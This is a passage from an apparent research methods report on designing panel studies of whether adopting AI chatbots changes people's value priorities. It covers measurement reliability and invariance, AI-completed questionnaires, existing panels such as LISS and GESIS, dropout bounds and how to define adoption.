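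GESIS recommends centring scores when comparing priorities because this corrects for differences in how people use the scale. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that a high average may show that someone is guided by values more than other people are, and centring discards that information. The choice can affect results considerably. In a meta-analysis they discuss, power correlates with agreeableness at −0.57 when researchers centre the scores and at −0.25 when they don't. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, concluded from simulated data that either approach can cause bias, so no general rule is possible.

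A panel study can report both raw and centred scores instead of relying on one. The estimated effect on a centred score equals the effect on the raw score minus the effect on the person's average rating. If researchers report all three effects, readers can see whether adopters changed their priorities or just began to give higher ratings. For a study of value priorities, the centred result should be the main one.

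### How reliably a questionnaire measures change

A questionnaire can measure people's values fairly well and still measure changes in them badly. Suppose scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the same reliability $R$ in both waves, and the random errors in one wave are unrelated to those in the other. As in the sample-size formula, the variance of the change is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$ if the scores correlate at $r$. Random error contributes $2\sigma^2(1-R)$ of this, which leaves $2\sigma^2(R-r)$ for true change. Therefore:

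$$\text{Reliability of change} = \frac{R-r}{1-r}$$

If each wave's measure has a reliability of 0.80 and the two waves correlate at 0.70, the reliability of the change score is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. Two-thirds of the variation in how much individuals seem to have changed is random error. These scores are too unreliable to use for picking out the people whom AI changed most. The error also weakens correlations with change. If value change truly correlated at 0.30 with the amount of AI use, the study would find a correlation of only about 0.17, even with a perfect measure of use.

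Researchers need to choose carefully which reliability they put into the formula. Vecchione's alpha for conservation was about 0.52, but the correlation between waves was 0.77. These figures would give a reliability of change of about −1, and a reliability can't be negative. This is probably because alpha counts a stable reaction to a particular item as error. For example, someone who rates modesty high and custom low in every wave is answering consistently, but she lowers alpha for tradition.

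The correlation over a few weeks is often a better guide to reliability, since few people's values will have changed in that time. Bardi, Lee and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years, which give a reliability of change of 0.75. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years, which give only 0.43. Both calculations combine different samples, and people who remember their first answers will make the short-term correlation too high.

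Researchers can estimate the average effect on adopters without accurate scores for individuals. Some people will score too high by chance and others too low, but these errors nearly cancel out when the adopter and comparison groups are large. Random error therefore makes the difference-in-differences estimate less precise but does not bias it. It does make an effect look smaller in standard deviations, because it widens the spread of scores. With a reliability of 0.80, an effect of 0.10 true standard deviations appears as 0.09. Random error can cause bias, however, if researchers match adopters and non-adopters on their first score, because each group's scores then regress towards its own mean.

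Errors that change with adoption are a more serious problem. If using AI makes people rate success 0.05 points higher without making them care more about it, the estimated effect of adoption will be 0.05 points too high. A larger sample would make researchers more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire measures the same thing, on the same scale, in every wave and group. Researchers test it with a model of how people answer each item:

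$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the answer and $\eta$ is the strength of the person's underlying value. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one unit, the intercept $\tau$ is the expected answer when $\eta$ is zero, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. For a study of AI use, researchers would fit the model to adopters and the comparison group, before and after adoption, and require more and more of it to be equal:

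| Level | What has to be equal | What researchers can't do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | Compare the value across waves or groups at all |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Compare the size of changes, or how strongly the value relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Compare average scores |

Difference-in-differences can remain unbiased under some failures of scalar invariance. If adopters have always rated an item 0.2 points higher than other people with the same values, subtracting their first score from their second removes the difference. If everyone starts to rate the item higher at the second wave, perhaps because of the news, subtracting the comparison group's change removes that shift too. Bias arises only when the intercept shifts by different amounts in the two groups.

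Unequal loadings are harder to deal with, because they can bias the result even if they never change. Suppose a value falls by 0.10 units in both groups, and the loadings are 1.0 for adopters and 0.7 for non-adopters. Adopters' answers fall by 0.10 and non-adopters' by 0.07, so researchers find an effect of −0.03 even though adoption had no effect.

A shift in one item can mislead a study. The PVQ-21 has a self-direction item about a person who values creativity and "likes to do things in his own original way". An adopter who drafts everything with a chatbot may feel that this describes her less well, even though originality matters to her as much as ever. If adopters' answers to this item fell by 0.2 points for that reason, the two-item self-direction score would fall by 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.8, that is an eighth of a standard deviation, which is larger than the effect a panel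 should be able to detect. Researchers should estimate the effect separately for every item. If answers to the creativity item fall but answers to the other self-direction item, about making one's own decisions, don't change, the drop is probably not a general change in self-direction.

Researchers test the equality requirements by adding them one by one and checking how much worse the model fits the data. In the GESIS comparison of 29 countries, requiring equal loadings hardly affected the fit of the PVQ-21 model, but requiring equal intercepts made the fit much worse. This rules out comparing average scores between countries. This problem matters less for a panel in one country, where researchers need the questionnaire to work consistently over time.

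The results over time are more encouraging. Vecchione found that the PVQ-21 worked the same way in both his Italian waves, except that the loading of one item, about having a good time, changed. Smallenbroek and Stanciu confirmed equal loadings and intercepts across the LISS waves for the four values with at least three items. They did not test stimulation, hedonism or self-direction, which have only one or two items each. *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* explains that even three items are too few to test the configural level when each value is modelled separately, because a three-item model fits perfectly by definition.

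Neither study compared people who had started using AI with people who hadn't, so a new study would need its own tests. Even if the data passed them, a measurement shift as large as an effect of 0.05 standard deviations might well go unnoticed, because researchers usually accept a small loss of fit. If all the items for a value shift together, the shift will appear in the model as a change in the value itself.

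Researchers should run these tests on raw ratings. Centred ratings always add up to zero, and this creates artificial negative correlations that distort the model.

**When the questionnaire changes.** The European Social Survey replaced the PVQ-21 with the revised scale in its 2025–26 round, and the German Socio-Economic Panel used the revised scale in 2025. Sommer and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores from the two scales. They expect the ranking of values to stay much the same but had no data to confirm it. For example, an old conformity item said that people should do what they're told, while a new one is about never breaking rules. If a panel switches scales between the waves before and after adoption, adopters and non-adopters may react differently to the new wording. The panel could give each version to a random half of its members for one wave to measure how much the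 switch itself changes scores in each group.

### When AI use changes answers but not values

**Response shift.** People's answers can change because they have adopted a new standard or now understand a question differently. Health researchers call this response shift, and some also include changes in what matters to a person. In a study of values, researchers want to detect changes in what matters, so only the other two kinds of change are errors.

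This can happen, as Sommer and colleagues found when they tested the revised scale in interviews with 21 people in Germany, including refugees from Ukraine. Several Ukrainians said they had changed since the war began and asked whether to answer as their present or their pre-war selves. In response, the developers added "now" to the instructions. An AI user who forms her opinions in conversation with a chatbot might have similar difficulty with the item about developing one's own opinions.

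Vecchione describes a French study from the first lockdown in which people completed the PVQ-21 twice, once for their usual lives and once for the period of the outbreak. When answering about the outbreak, they gave more weight to conservation and less to openness and self-enhancement. Some of this may have been real change, but the same people gave both sets of answers at almost the same time. If adopters start answering with their working lives in mind because they use AI at work, their scores could shift in the same way.

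Researchers can test for new standards by asking everybody to rate the same fictional people in each wave. Participants might read about a woman who turns down a promotion to keep control of her time, and rate how much she values independence. If adopters' ratings of her change and other people's don't, adopters have probably begun to use the scale differently. Researchers can also ask people to pick the most and least important values from short lists, as in the Australian pandemic study that Vecchione cites, so that it makes no difference how generously somebody uses a rating scale. Both methods work best if researchers start using them before participants adopt AI.

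**Panel conditioning.** Answering the same questions repeatedly can also change people's answers. They may start to think about their values, repeat what they said last time or hurry through a familiar page. Difference-in-differences removes this effect if it is equally strong in both groups, but one group may have answered the questions more often than the other. LISS regularly recruits new members, and the people in Smallenbroek and Stanciu's sample had answered the value questions between one and eight times.

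The resulting bias is probably small. Suppose scores rise by 0.05 standard deviations between someone's first and second interview and then stay level. If the wave before adoption is the first interview for 40% of adopters and 20% of the comparison group, the false effect is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01 standard deviations. Researchers can remove most of this bias by comparing people who have completed the same number of interviews. They should also ask about values before AI, so that questions about chatbots don't influence how people describe themselves.

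Respondents can have AI answer a questionnaire for them, by pasting it into a chatbot or letting an AI agent fill it in. This is easier online than in front of an interviewer, and the European Social Survey is moving from interviews to online and paper questionnaires. LISS pays its members a small fee for each questionnaire they complete, which gives them a reason to finish quickly.

This error is especially awkward for a study of AI adoption because it can't occur in waves from before people had chatbots, and afterwards it will occur mainly among adopters. Neither subtraction in the difference-in-differences therefore removes it. The bias is the share of adopters who let AI answer, multiplied by the average difference between the AI's answers and their own. If 5% do so and the answers differ by one point on the six-point scale, the false effect is 0.05 points, or about 0.06 standard deviations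 when the standard deviation is 0.8. With the same one-point difference, the share would have to stay under 1% to keep the bias below 0.01 standard deviations.

Tick-box questions leave no writing style to examine, so researchers need other checks:

- **Time.** Schwartz reports that 90% of people take two to five minutes over the PVQ-21, so someone who finishes in 20 seconds has either used AI or not read it. An AI agent can also work slowly, so a normal time proves little.
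- **Earlier answers.** A chatbot that knows nothing about the respondent will not reproduce her usual pattern of high and low ratings. Researchers can compare her answers with her own earlier waves, and with the answers that common chatbots give to the same questionnaire.
- **Interviews.** The panel can assign a random group of members to answer by telephone or in person. If the apparent effect of AI exists only online, AI-written answers are a likely reason, although people also present themselves differently to an interviewer.
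- **A direct question.** Researchers can ask whether people used AI to answer and promise that they will still be paid. Some will not admit it, so the result is a minimum.

Excluding every adopter whose answers look unfamiliar could remove the effect the study is looking for, because a person whose values have changed will also depart from her earlier pattern. It is better to set the exclusion rule in advance, apply it equally to adopters and the comparison group, and report the estimate with and without the excluded people.

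## Panels that measured values before people used AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so a panel that starts now can measure values before AI use only in people who have not yet adopted it. For everyone else, researchers need answers collected years ago for other purposes. Few panels have everything the design needs, but two come close, and a short extra questionnaire could supply most of what they lack.

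### What the panel has to contain

A usable panel has four features:

- It measured values at least twice before adoption, and preferably three or more times. With one earlier wave, researchers can calculate a difference-in-differences but can't see whether adopters and the comparison group were already changing at different rates. A second earlier wave gives them one such change to compare. A third helps them tell a steady drift from a blip.
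- It asked the same value questions again afterwards.
- It has a dated measure of AI use, so that researchers know which waves came before adoption and which came after.
- It gives each person one identifier that links all these answers.

Whether a wave counts as a baseline depends on when a person started using AI and on what counts as AI. A survey in spring 2024 is a baseline for somebody who started in 2025 but not for somebody who started in 2023. In the invitation to the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends Wave3 Survey*, "AI" includes Siri and Alexa as well as ChatGPT. By that definition, many people adopted AI long before 2022, so a wave from that year would be too late to be their baseline.

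Researchers who lack a baseline can ask people what they used to value, as Balceraite and colleagues did, but memory can distort their answers. Suppose a woman's score for achievement was 4.0 before she used AI and is 4.4 now. If her memory of her old values has moved halfway towards her present ones, she will report 4.2, and the measured change will be 0.2 instead of 0.4. Subtracting the comparison group's change doesn't correct this error, because it doesn't affect people whose values stayed the same. Memory can also exaggerate change, since someone who believes that chatbots have changed her may remember her old values as more different than they were.

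A panel with old answers on file could test this by asking members what they answered in 2020 and comparing their replies with the record. The test would show how well those members remember, but only people without such a record would need a correction based on it, and their memories may work differently. Researchers can establish years later when someone adopted AI, since she can look up when she opened an account or had her first saved conversation, but they cannot reconstruct the values she held at the time.

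### Which panels come closest

| Panel | Sample | Value questions | AI-use questions | Access | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISS, Netherlands | 5,568 people invited in 2026 | Rokeach items in seven waves from 2008 to 2020, and in 2026 | Ever used a chatbot, September 2025 (1,417 people) | Signed user statement, non-profit research | Date of first use, for the whole panel |
| GESIS Panel.pop, Germany | General population, about 5,000 at the start | Every year since 2014 | No yearly AI module | GESIS data archive | AI use |
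| GESIS Panel.dbd, Germany | 2,568 people in the first data release | None in the AI module | ChatGPT use, end of 2023 | GESIS data archive | Values before adoption |
| Socio-Economic Panel, Germany | General population, about 30,000 | Older questions from 1990 to 2016, revised Human Values Scale in 2025 | Unclear | Contract with the institute DIW Berlin | Same questions before and after |
| German Ageing Survey | 4,442 people aged 40 or over in 2008 | PVQ-21 in 2008, later waves unclear | Unclear | German Centre of Gerontology | Recent values, AI use |
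| SSJDA Panel, Japan | 1,528 people aged 20 to 42 in 2023 | Unclear | Frequency of use, October 2023 | Social Science Japan Data Archive | Values |
| Tübingen panel, United States | Six waves, September 2024 to July 2025 | None in its description | Repeated in a survey series on AI use | Institute's online repository | Values, early baselines |

Where the table says "unclear", the codebooks for the individual waves should settle the question.

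The Dutch **LISS** panel is the best candidate because it has asked about both values and AI use, and one identifier links the answers. Its personality questionnaire for May and June 2026 contains all 36 Rokeach items, and 4,303 of the 5,568 people invited responded (Marchand, 2026, *Personality > Wave 18*). Leijen and colleagues have published the data and code from their study of the seven earlier waves, so a new team would not have to rebuild the series from scratch.

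The ideal last baseline would be the wave that ran from 2 May to 28 June 2022 (Marchand, 2022, *Personality > Wave 14*), ending five months before ChatGPT's launch. Researchers should check that it included the value items, because the seven waves that Leijen and colleagues used span twelve years, so some waves may lack them. If this one does, the last baseline before the launch may be from 2020, when the pandemic had just begun. Researchers would then have to separate any effect of AI from two more years of other events.

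For many people, the later waves are also baselines. Most Dutch people had not started using generative AI in May 2024 (University of Amsterdam, *70% of Dutch people don't use generative AI*, 2024). That year, 23% of people aged 12 and over had created texts, videos or images with AI (Statistics Netherlands, *Nearly a quarter of Dutch population use AI programs such as ChatGPT*). The personality questionnaire went out again in 2024 and between May and June 2025 (Marchand, *Personality > Wave 17*, 2026). Someone who started using AI in July 2025 could have three recent baselines if all those waves asked about values.

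The LISS panel's main weakness is its data on when people adopted AI. *AI chatbots for health related questions* (Krahmer, 2026) documents a LISS survey from September 2025 that asked "Have you ever used an AI chatbot?" but not when people first used one. Only 1,417 people responded, because the researchers invited only members who had completed the third wave of a study by AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities. If the earlier AlgoSoc waves also recorded use, researchers could identify some people who adopted AI between two surveys. One AlgoSoc survey asked 1,220 LISS members how likely they were to consult a chatbot about an election, but their answers can't show when they adopted AI because the question was about their intentions on one topic.

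The sample of 1,417 is also too small. The smallest effect it could reliably detect would be 0.14 standard deviations, assuming the Dutch correlation of 0.53 between waves, one wave before adoption and one after, and equal numbers of adopters and non-adopters. This would fall to 0.08 if all 4,303 people who responded in 2026 reported their AI use and had an earlier value score. Averaging three waves before adoption and two after would lower it to about 0.05, the effect size a panel should be able to detect. The actual figure would be higher because some of these people joined too late to have three waves before adoption.

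The two GESIS panels have easily confused names but survey different people. GESIS Panel.pop is the general population panel that uses HOVS17. Lechner and colleagues say yearly use began in 2013, but GESIS's published schedule lists the values module from 2014. A 2014 start gives nine rounds before ChatGPT's launch.

GESIS revised the panel's questionnaires and their layout in 2020, and moved the values module from late summer to early summer in 2021. The cleanest baselines are therefore from 2020, 2021 and 2022, just enough to meet the stricter requirement. The panel also surveys people who don't answer online, which helps with the comparison group because people who avoid the internet are unlikely to use chatbots.

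None of the panel's yearly modules is about AI, but the module on media use or the one on work and leisure, which GESIS revised in 2023, could include a question about it. Those questionnaires are the first place to look. Without such a question, researchers can't tell which of the panelists whose values were measured went on to adopt AI.

A module in GESIS Panel.dbd measured ChatGPT use but included no questions about values. According to *DigiVox* (Wagner, Donnay and Stier, 2025), respondents could say that they used ChatGPT regularly, occasionally, once or twice to try it out, or never, or that they did not know what it was. Researchers can't fill the gap with answers about values from Panel.pop, because its respondents are different people.

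Panel.dbd's sample is also less representative. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram brought in 1,768 members, and another 800 came from a random sample of the population. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) reports that fewer than 48% of all members had ever used ChatGPT at the end of 2023, and that regular use was twice as common among members recruited through the advertisements. If other modules turn out to measure values, they will provide baselines only for the roughly half of members who had not yet tried ChatGPT.

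The German Socio-Economic Panel is large and has measured values since 1990, but its 2025 wave used the revised Human Values Scale, so researchers can't directly compare its old and new scores. The 2025 wave could still be a good baseline for people who adopt AI later, if the panel repeats the scale.

The German Ageing Survey used the PVQ-21 in 2008 with people who were 62 years old on average (Beller and Geyer, 2021, *Personal Values Strongly Predict Study Dropout*). They would now be about 80, and few of them are likely to have taken up AI. It would also be hard to attribute a change over 18 years to any one cause. The survey is more useful here as evidence about who leaves a panel.

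The codebooks of several other long-running studies are worth searching, first for a value questionnaire that the study has repeated and then for questions about AI use: the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study, Understanding Society in Britain, HILDA in Australia, and the Understanding America Study and Pew's American Trends Panel in the United States. All of them began before ChatGPT, but that meets only one of the four requirements. General panels often measure personality, life satisfaction and political opinions, but these aren't substitutes for value priorities. The European Social Survey's web panel recruits people who took part in the main survey, where they answered its value questions. That provides one baseline per person, and a second only if the web panel repeats the scale.

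### Panels that began after ChatGPT

Newer panels on AI use ask about AI often and in detail, but they began after many people had already adopted it. For example, researchers in Tübingen surveyed an American sample every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* (Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues) describes the survey as covering behaviour, attitudes, knowledge and perceptions related to generative AI.

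Even if the questionnaires had included basic values, they would have produced baselines only for late adopters. Someone who first used a chatbot in February 2025 would have three waves before adoption and three after, while someone who had used one since early 2023 would have none before. Researchers could estimate an effect for late adopters, but people who waited more than two years probably differ from those who signed up in the first month. If Schwartz is right about who adopts innovations, late adopters put more weight on security and conformity. The effect on them may be larger or smaller than the effect on early adopters.

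The first and last Tübingen waves are also so close together that ordinary change in most values between them would be at most about 0.03 standard deviations. A slow effect of AI would hardly have begun in that time, but a panel with frequent waves is well suited to finding an effect that appears quickly and fades.

How late a panel can first measure values and still reach most people before they use AI depends on the country. Kanoh (2026), in *What Determines Acceptance of the Generative AI Age?*, analysed answers from 1,528 young Japanese adults in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's launch, and found that 21.7% had used any generative AI. Kanoh also cites official figures in which use among the Japanese population rose from 9.1% in the 2023 survey to 26.7% a year later. A Japanese panel that first measured values in 2023 would therefore have reached most people before they used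 AI, while many more people had already used it when an American panel started in late 2024.

### Adding an adoption history to an old panel

For LISS and GESIS Panel.pop, the cheapest solution is to ask the existing members about their past use of AI and link their answers to the values they reported years earlier. Such an adoption-history module can be short:

1. Has the person ever used a generative AI system?
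2. In which month and year did they first use one, and when did they start using it regularly?
3. Did they start by their own choice, or because an employer or school introduced it?
4. How often do they use it now, and have they stopped for any long period?

Everyone should get the first question, including people who seem unlikely to use AI, because the comparison group has to be people who have confirmed that they don't use it. Later waves then need to cover only what has changed since the previous one. Adoption dates will also be more accurate for future adopters than for people who adopted in 2023, because they will come from regular records instead of memory.

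GESIS reserves only five to seven minutes of each wave for its yearly modules, and other researchers want some of that time. *The Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)* describes a brief questionnaire for socio-economic panels, with wording checked in 30 interviews and an online test with 1,084 people in Germany. To save time, each respondent gets only some of the scenarios about AI, and researchers use statistical models to deal with the planned gaps. That works for attitudes, where the aim is to describe a group, but it would not work for the date of adoption, which the design needs for each person.

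The module on AI use should go out separately from the value questions, or after them. LISS panel members answer the value questions in May and June, so September would be a good month for the module. If someone then leaves the panel before the next value wave, researchers at least know whether that person had adopted AI.

LISS is open to such requests. Researchers specify the size and composition of the sample, the timing, whether they want one measurement or several, and the content of the questions, and Centerdata then provides a price (Centerdata, *LISS panel*). An annual grant also funds studies in the panel. Other researchers can use the data after twelve months according to Centerdata, or six according to the LISS panel's *Use the data*. The LISS Data Archive (2025) serves academic researchers and policymakers who do non-profit research, so a company studying its own chatbot might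 not qualify.

A survey module on adoption history added in 2026 can cover only the panel members who stayed until then, and they may not be typical of the people who gave the early answers.

### When people leave the panel

Values themselves affect who stays. Beller and Geyer looked at whether the 4,442 people who described their values to the German Ageing Survey in 2008 took part again in 2011, 2014 or 2017. About 40% never did. The researchers then related each value to dropout, after adjusting for age, income, sex and whether the person worked:

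| Value in 2008 | Odds of dropping out, for a score one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| Power, achievement | 27% higher |
| Security | 20% higher |
| Conformity | 19% higher |
| Tradition | No difference |
| Hedonism | 7% lower |
| Stimulation | 12% lower |
| Universalism | 16% lower |
| Benevolence | 21% lower |
| Self-direction | 23% lower |

Odds that are 27% higher raise a 40% chance of leaving to about 46%. Beller and Geyer suggest that people take part in surveys partly to help others, which would explain the result for benevolence. They count everyone who did not return as a dropout, and in a sample this old some will have died or been too ill to answer.

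The difference-in-differences estimate is still right for the people who stay in the panel if the same kinds of people leave both groups at the same rate and those who stay would have changed in parallel without AI. A higher dropout rate among adopters does not by itself bias the estimate, as long as people leave at random. Dropout causes bias when the people who leave would have changed by a different amount from those who stay, and this difference is not the same in both groups.

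**Weighting can correct for uneven dropout.** Suppose a study starts with 100 adopters who scored high on benevolence and 100 who scored low. In the later wave, 80 of the high scorers and 50 of the low scorers answer. Benevolence has fallen by 0.02 points among the high scorers and by 0.10 among the low scorers. The average fall is 0.05 among the 130 who remain, but it would have been 0.06 among all 200, because fewer low scorers answered.

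Researchers can correct this by weighting each person who stays by one divided by the chance that somebody like them stays. The high scorers count 1/0.8 = 1.25 times each and the low scorers 1/0.5 = 2 times each, so the average fall is 0.06 again. In practice, researchers estimate the chance of staying with a statistical model that uses everything the panel recorded before adoption, such as values, age, income and how regularly the person answered earlier waves. The model should leave out values measured after adoption, since they may already reflect an effect of AI.

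Weighting assumes that, within each half, the people who left changed as much as those who stayed. This assumption fails if the change makes people leave. If AI use made some adopters less helpful and they therefore stopped answering surveys, nothing in the early waves would distinguish them from adopters who did not change, so the study would underestimate the fall in benevolence.

**Bounds.** Researchers who can't rule out bias from dropout can calculate how far it could have distorted the result. In *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection*, Rathnayake, Negi and colleagues (2024) show that comparing only the people who answered both times is generally biased if dropout is related to how the outcome would have changed, even when it is unrelated to who adopts. Instead of a single estimate, they calculate a lower and an upper limit, called bounds.

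The method starts from whether each person who answered the first wave would answer the later wave with and without adopting AI. Some people would answer either way, and the method estimates the average effect of adoption on the adopters in this group. Others would answer only if they adopted, or only if they did not. Nobody can tell which group a given person belongs to, because each person is observed either with adoption or without it. But the shares of people who stay in the panel give some indication of how common each group is.

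Here is an invented example. Twelve adopters and twelve non-adopters answer the first wave. Ten adopters (83%) and nine non-adopters (75%) answer the later one. Assume that adoption never makes anyone leave, and that without AI the adopters would have stayed at the same 75% rate as the non-adopters. Then nine of the ten remaining adopters would have stayed anyway, and one stayed only because of AI:

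$$\text{Share who would have stayed anyway} = \frac{0.75}{0.833} = 0.9$$

The ten adopters' scores for self-enhancement changed by −0.7, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 points. The non-adopters' scores fell by 0.02 on average. Since any of the ten could be the extra person, the researchers leave out first the largest rise and then the largest fall:

| Adopters included | Average change among adopters | Difference-in-differences |
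|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| All except the one with the largest rise | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| All except the one with the largest fall | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The effect on adopters who would have stayed in the panel even without adopting AI lies between −0.02 and 0.15, provided that their values and those of similar non-adopters would have changed in parallel without AI. The ordinary estimate, here 0.07, always falls within these bounds, so researchers can't use them to disprove it. If more adopters than non-adopters leave, researchers can trim the comparison group instead, provided they assume that adoption never makes anyone stay.

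With thousands of people, chance matters less, but the bounds stay wide. Suppose that changes follow a bell curve and that scores correlate at 0.7 between the two waves. Leaving out the tenth of adopters with the highest or lowest changes then moves the adopters' average by 0.15 standard deviations, which is more than the effect the panel is meant to detect. To keep the bounds within 0.05 of the ordinary estimate, the two groups would have to remain in the panel at nearly the same rate, for example 80% and 78%. With a tenth trimmed, averaging two waves before and two waves after adoption reduces the distance from the estimate to each bound only from 0.15 to about 0.11.

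If adoption might make some people stay in the panel and others leave, the bounds are much wider. With the same retention rates of 83% and 75%, as few as 70% of the remaining adopters and 78% of the remaining non-adopters might be people who would have stayed either way. Researchers then have to trim both groups, and the bounds reach almost 0.7 standard deviations to each side.

The bounds describe the worst case, and the likely bias is much smaller. Suppose the chance of leaving depends on benevolence at the later wave as strongly as it did on benevolence in 2008 in the German data. If 40% of non-adopters and 30% of adopters leave, and scores correlate at 0.7, the false effect would be a little under 0.01 standard deviations. The bias would be large only if people left because of the change itself or something closely tied to it. It is worth reporting both the bounds and a calculation like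 this, because wide bounds alone could make a sound study look worthless.

The assumption about equal rates of staying may not hold in a study of AI. In the German survey by Kero and colleagues, ChatGPT users gave more weight to excitement and less to conformity, and in the Ageing Survey people with those priorities were more likely to stay. Adopters may therefore stay more often because of the values they already held, rather than because of AI. The method of Rathnayake and colleagues allows researchers to make the calculation separately for people with similar characteristics and then combine the results. In a values panel, those characteristics should include early values as well as age. Rathnayake and colleagues also suggest checking whether the two groups stayed at similar rates before adoption.

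The method also requires researchers to know which of the people who left had adopted AI. In most panels they don't, because people who leave before the first question about AI never report whether they use it. Researchers could address this with the September module described above, or by sending former members a single question about AI use, which some will answer even if they are tired of long questionnaires.

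## Defining who adopted AI, and when

Almost three-quarters of Swiss internet users had tried generative AI by 2025, but only about one in six used it every day. Both figures come from *Use of the Internet and Generative AI in Switzerland 2025* (Latzer, Festic and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,078 people. Researchers must decide which of these people count as adopters, and that decision affects both the size of the estimate and its meaning.

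### Choosing a threshold

| Threshold | Question it answers | Swiss internet users who passed it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First use | How do people's values change once they have tried AI? | 73% |
| Use at least once a month | How do values change when AI becomes a habit? | 47% |
| Daily use | How do values change when AI is part of most days? | 17% |
| Hours of use | Do values change more in people who use AI more? | No single cut-off |
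| Use for personal advice | How do values change when people discuss their own decisions with AI? | Not asked |

Someone who once asked a chatbot for a birthday poem has used AI for a few minutes, while a daily user may have had hundreds of conversations. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found after a whole conversation faded within minutes, so there is little reason to expect trying a chatbot once to affect someone's values a year later.

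Counting both people as adopters therefore dilutes the estimate. In the Swiss survey, 12% had tried AI once and 13% used it less than once a month, together about a third of everyone who had ever used it. If AI shifted the values of people who used it at least monthly by 0.10 standard deviations and had no effect on the rest, the average effect on all adopters would be 0.066. A study would need more than twice as many people to detect that effect as to detect one of 0.10.

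A higher threshold doesn't help if everyone below it joins the comparison group, because almost half of that group would then have used AI. It is better to compare regular users with people who have never used AI, and to report occasional users separately. But people decide whether to keep using AI after they have tried it. If the people whose values shift are the ones who keep using it, a study of regular users will overstate the effect of starting, so researchers should also report the estimate for everyone who tried AI.

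Even when only regular users count as adopters, their baseline should come from before their first use. Suppose a woman tries a chatbot in January and starts using it every week in September. If she answers the value questions in May, her answers may already reflect some effect of AI. Researchers need the date of her first use to choose her baseline, and the date she began regular use to decide whether she is an adopter.

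The questionnaire should ask about specific frequencies, such as "weekly" or "daily". "Regularly", an option in the German module by Wagner and colleagues, could mean every day to one person and once a year to another. That module also included a multiple-choice question about what ChatGPT is, which helps identify people whose answers are about something other than ChatGPT.

**Hours of use** distinguish light from heavy users, but even computer records measure them poorly. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) counted page requests instead of time because people switch between browser tabs or leave a page open while they do something else. An hour spent correcting spreadsheets may also affect a person's values less than ten minutes spent discussing whether to leave a spouse.

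**Use for personal advice** is the threshold closest to the kind of conversation that might affect values, but it may be much less common than general use. In a Swiss survey from March 2026, 42% of adults used AI to search the internet and 31% used it for daily work such as drafting texts, while 55.5% said they would never confide psychological problems to a chatbot, according to Watson's *So viele Schweizerinnen und Schweizer nutzen KI-Tools im Alltag*. A serious drawback of this threshold is that people often seek advice because of a divorce, an illness or a lost job, and these events can change their values without AI.

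For a first study, monthly use is a reasonable main threshold, since it excludes people who only tried AI out of curiosity and still leaves a large group of adopters. Researchers should commit to this threshold before they see the results and then repeat the analysis with the other thresholds.

### Finding the adoption date

The simplest method is to ask about AI use in every wave. Someone who says no in one wave and yes in the next started between the two. Yearly waves can make this estimate too imprecise. Suppose researchers ask a panel about AI each September and about values each May. Someone who first reports using AI in September 2027 may have started before or after she answered the value questions that May, so researchers can't tell whether her May answers are a baseline. The month of first use, recorded in the adoption-history module, usually solves this problem.

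People report recent AI use fairly accurately. The experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gave randomly chosen students access to ChatGPT for a learning task. Access increased AI use by 65.9 percentage points according to account records and 60.9 points according to the students themselves.

People seem to be much worse at remembering isolated uses from years ago. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, whether they had ever used AI to help with one. Only 11% said yes. The researchers also examined ChatGPT histories donated by 408 other workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found such help in 68% of the histories.

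The donors used ChatGPT more than the people in the survey, 63% of whom used it weekly. But if 68% of those weekly users had ever used it for a study, and nobody else had, the share in the survey would have been 43%. This comparison is rough because the donors may not be typical of weekly users. Embarrassment probably explains little of the gap, because a method that hid each person's answer raised the estimate only to 14%, and that difference could be due to chance. Forgetting is a more likely explanation, since ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the donors' submissions. A first try at a chatbot is also an isolated event, so people may remember when AI became a habit better than when they first used it.

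**Browsing records** don't depend on memory. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses data from software that recorded the websites visited on home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted a household as an adopter from its first visit to ChatGPT, and separately measured how many seconds it spent there. The other sites people visited in the half hour around each ChatGPT visit were mostly for education, job searches and other practical tasks, which suggests what they were using ChatGPT for.

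However, the software missed phones, and the researchers excluded computers that belonged to employers. In the records, 9.3% of households had used ChatGPT by the end of 2023, and 16.3% a year later. But in surveys cited by Blank and colleagues, 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT by February 2024, and about a third had used some form of generative AI outside work by late 2024. Complete records should have shown more adoption than surveys of individuals, because a household counts as an adopter if any member uses ChatGPT.

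The records also cover a household rather than one person, which is a problem for a study of values. A father may answer the questionnaire when only his daughter uses ChatGPT on the family computer. If he started using it on his phone in spring and first used it on the computer in autumn, the records will put his adoption months too late.

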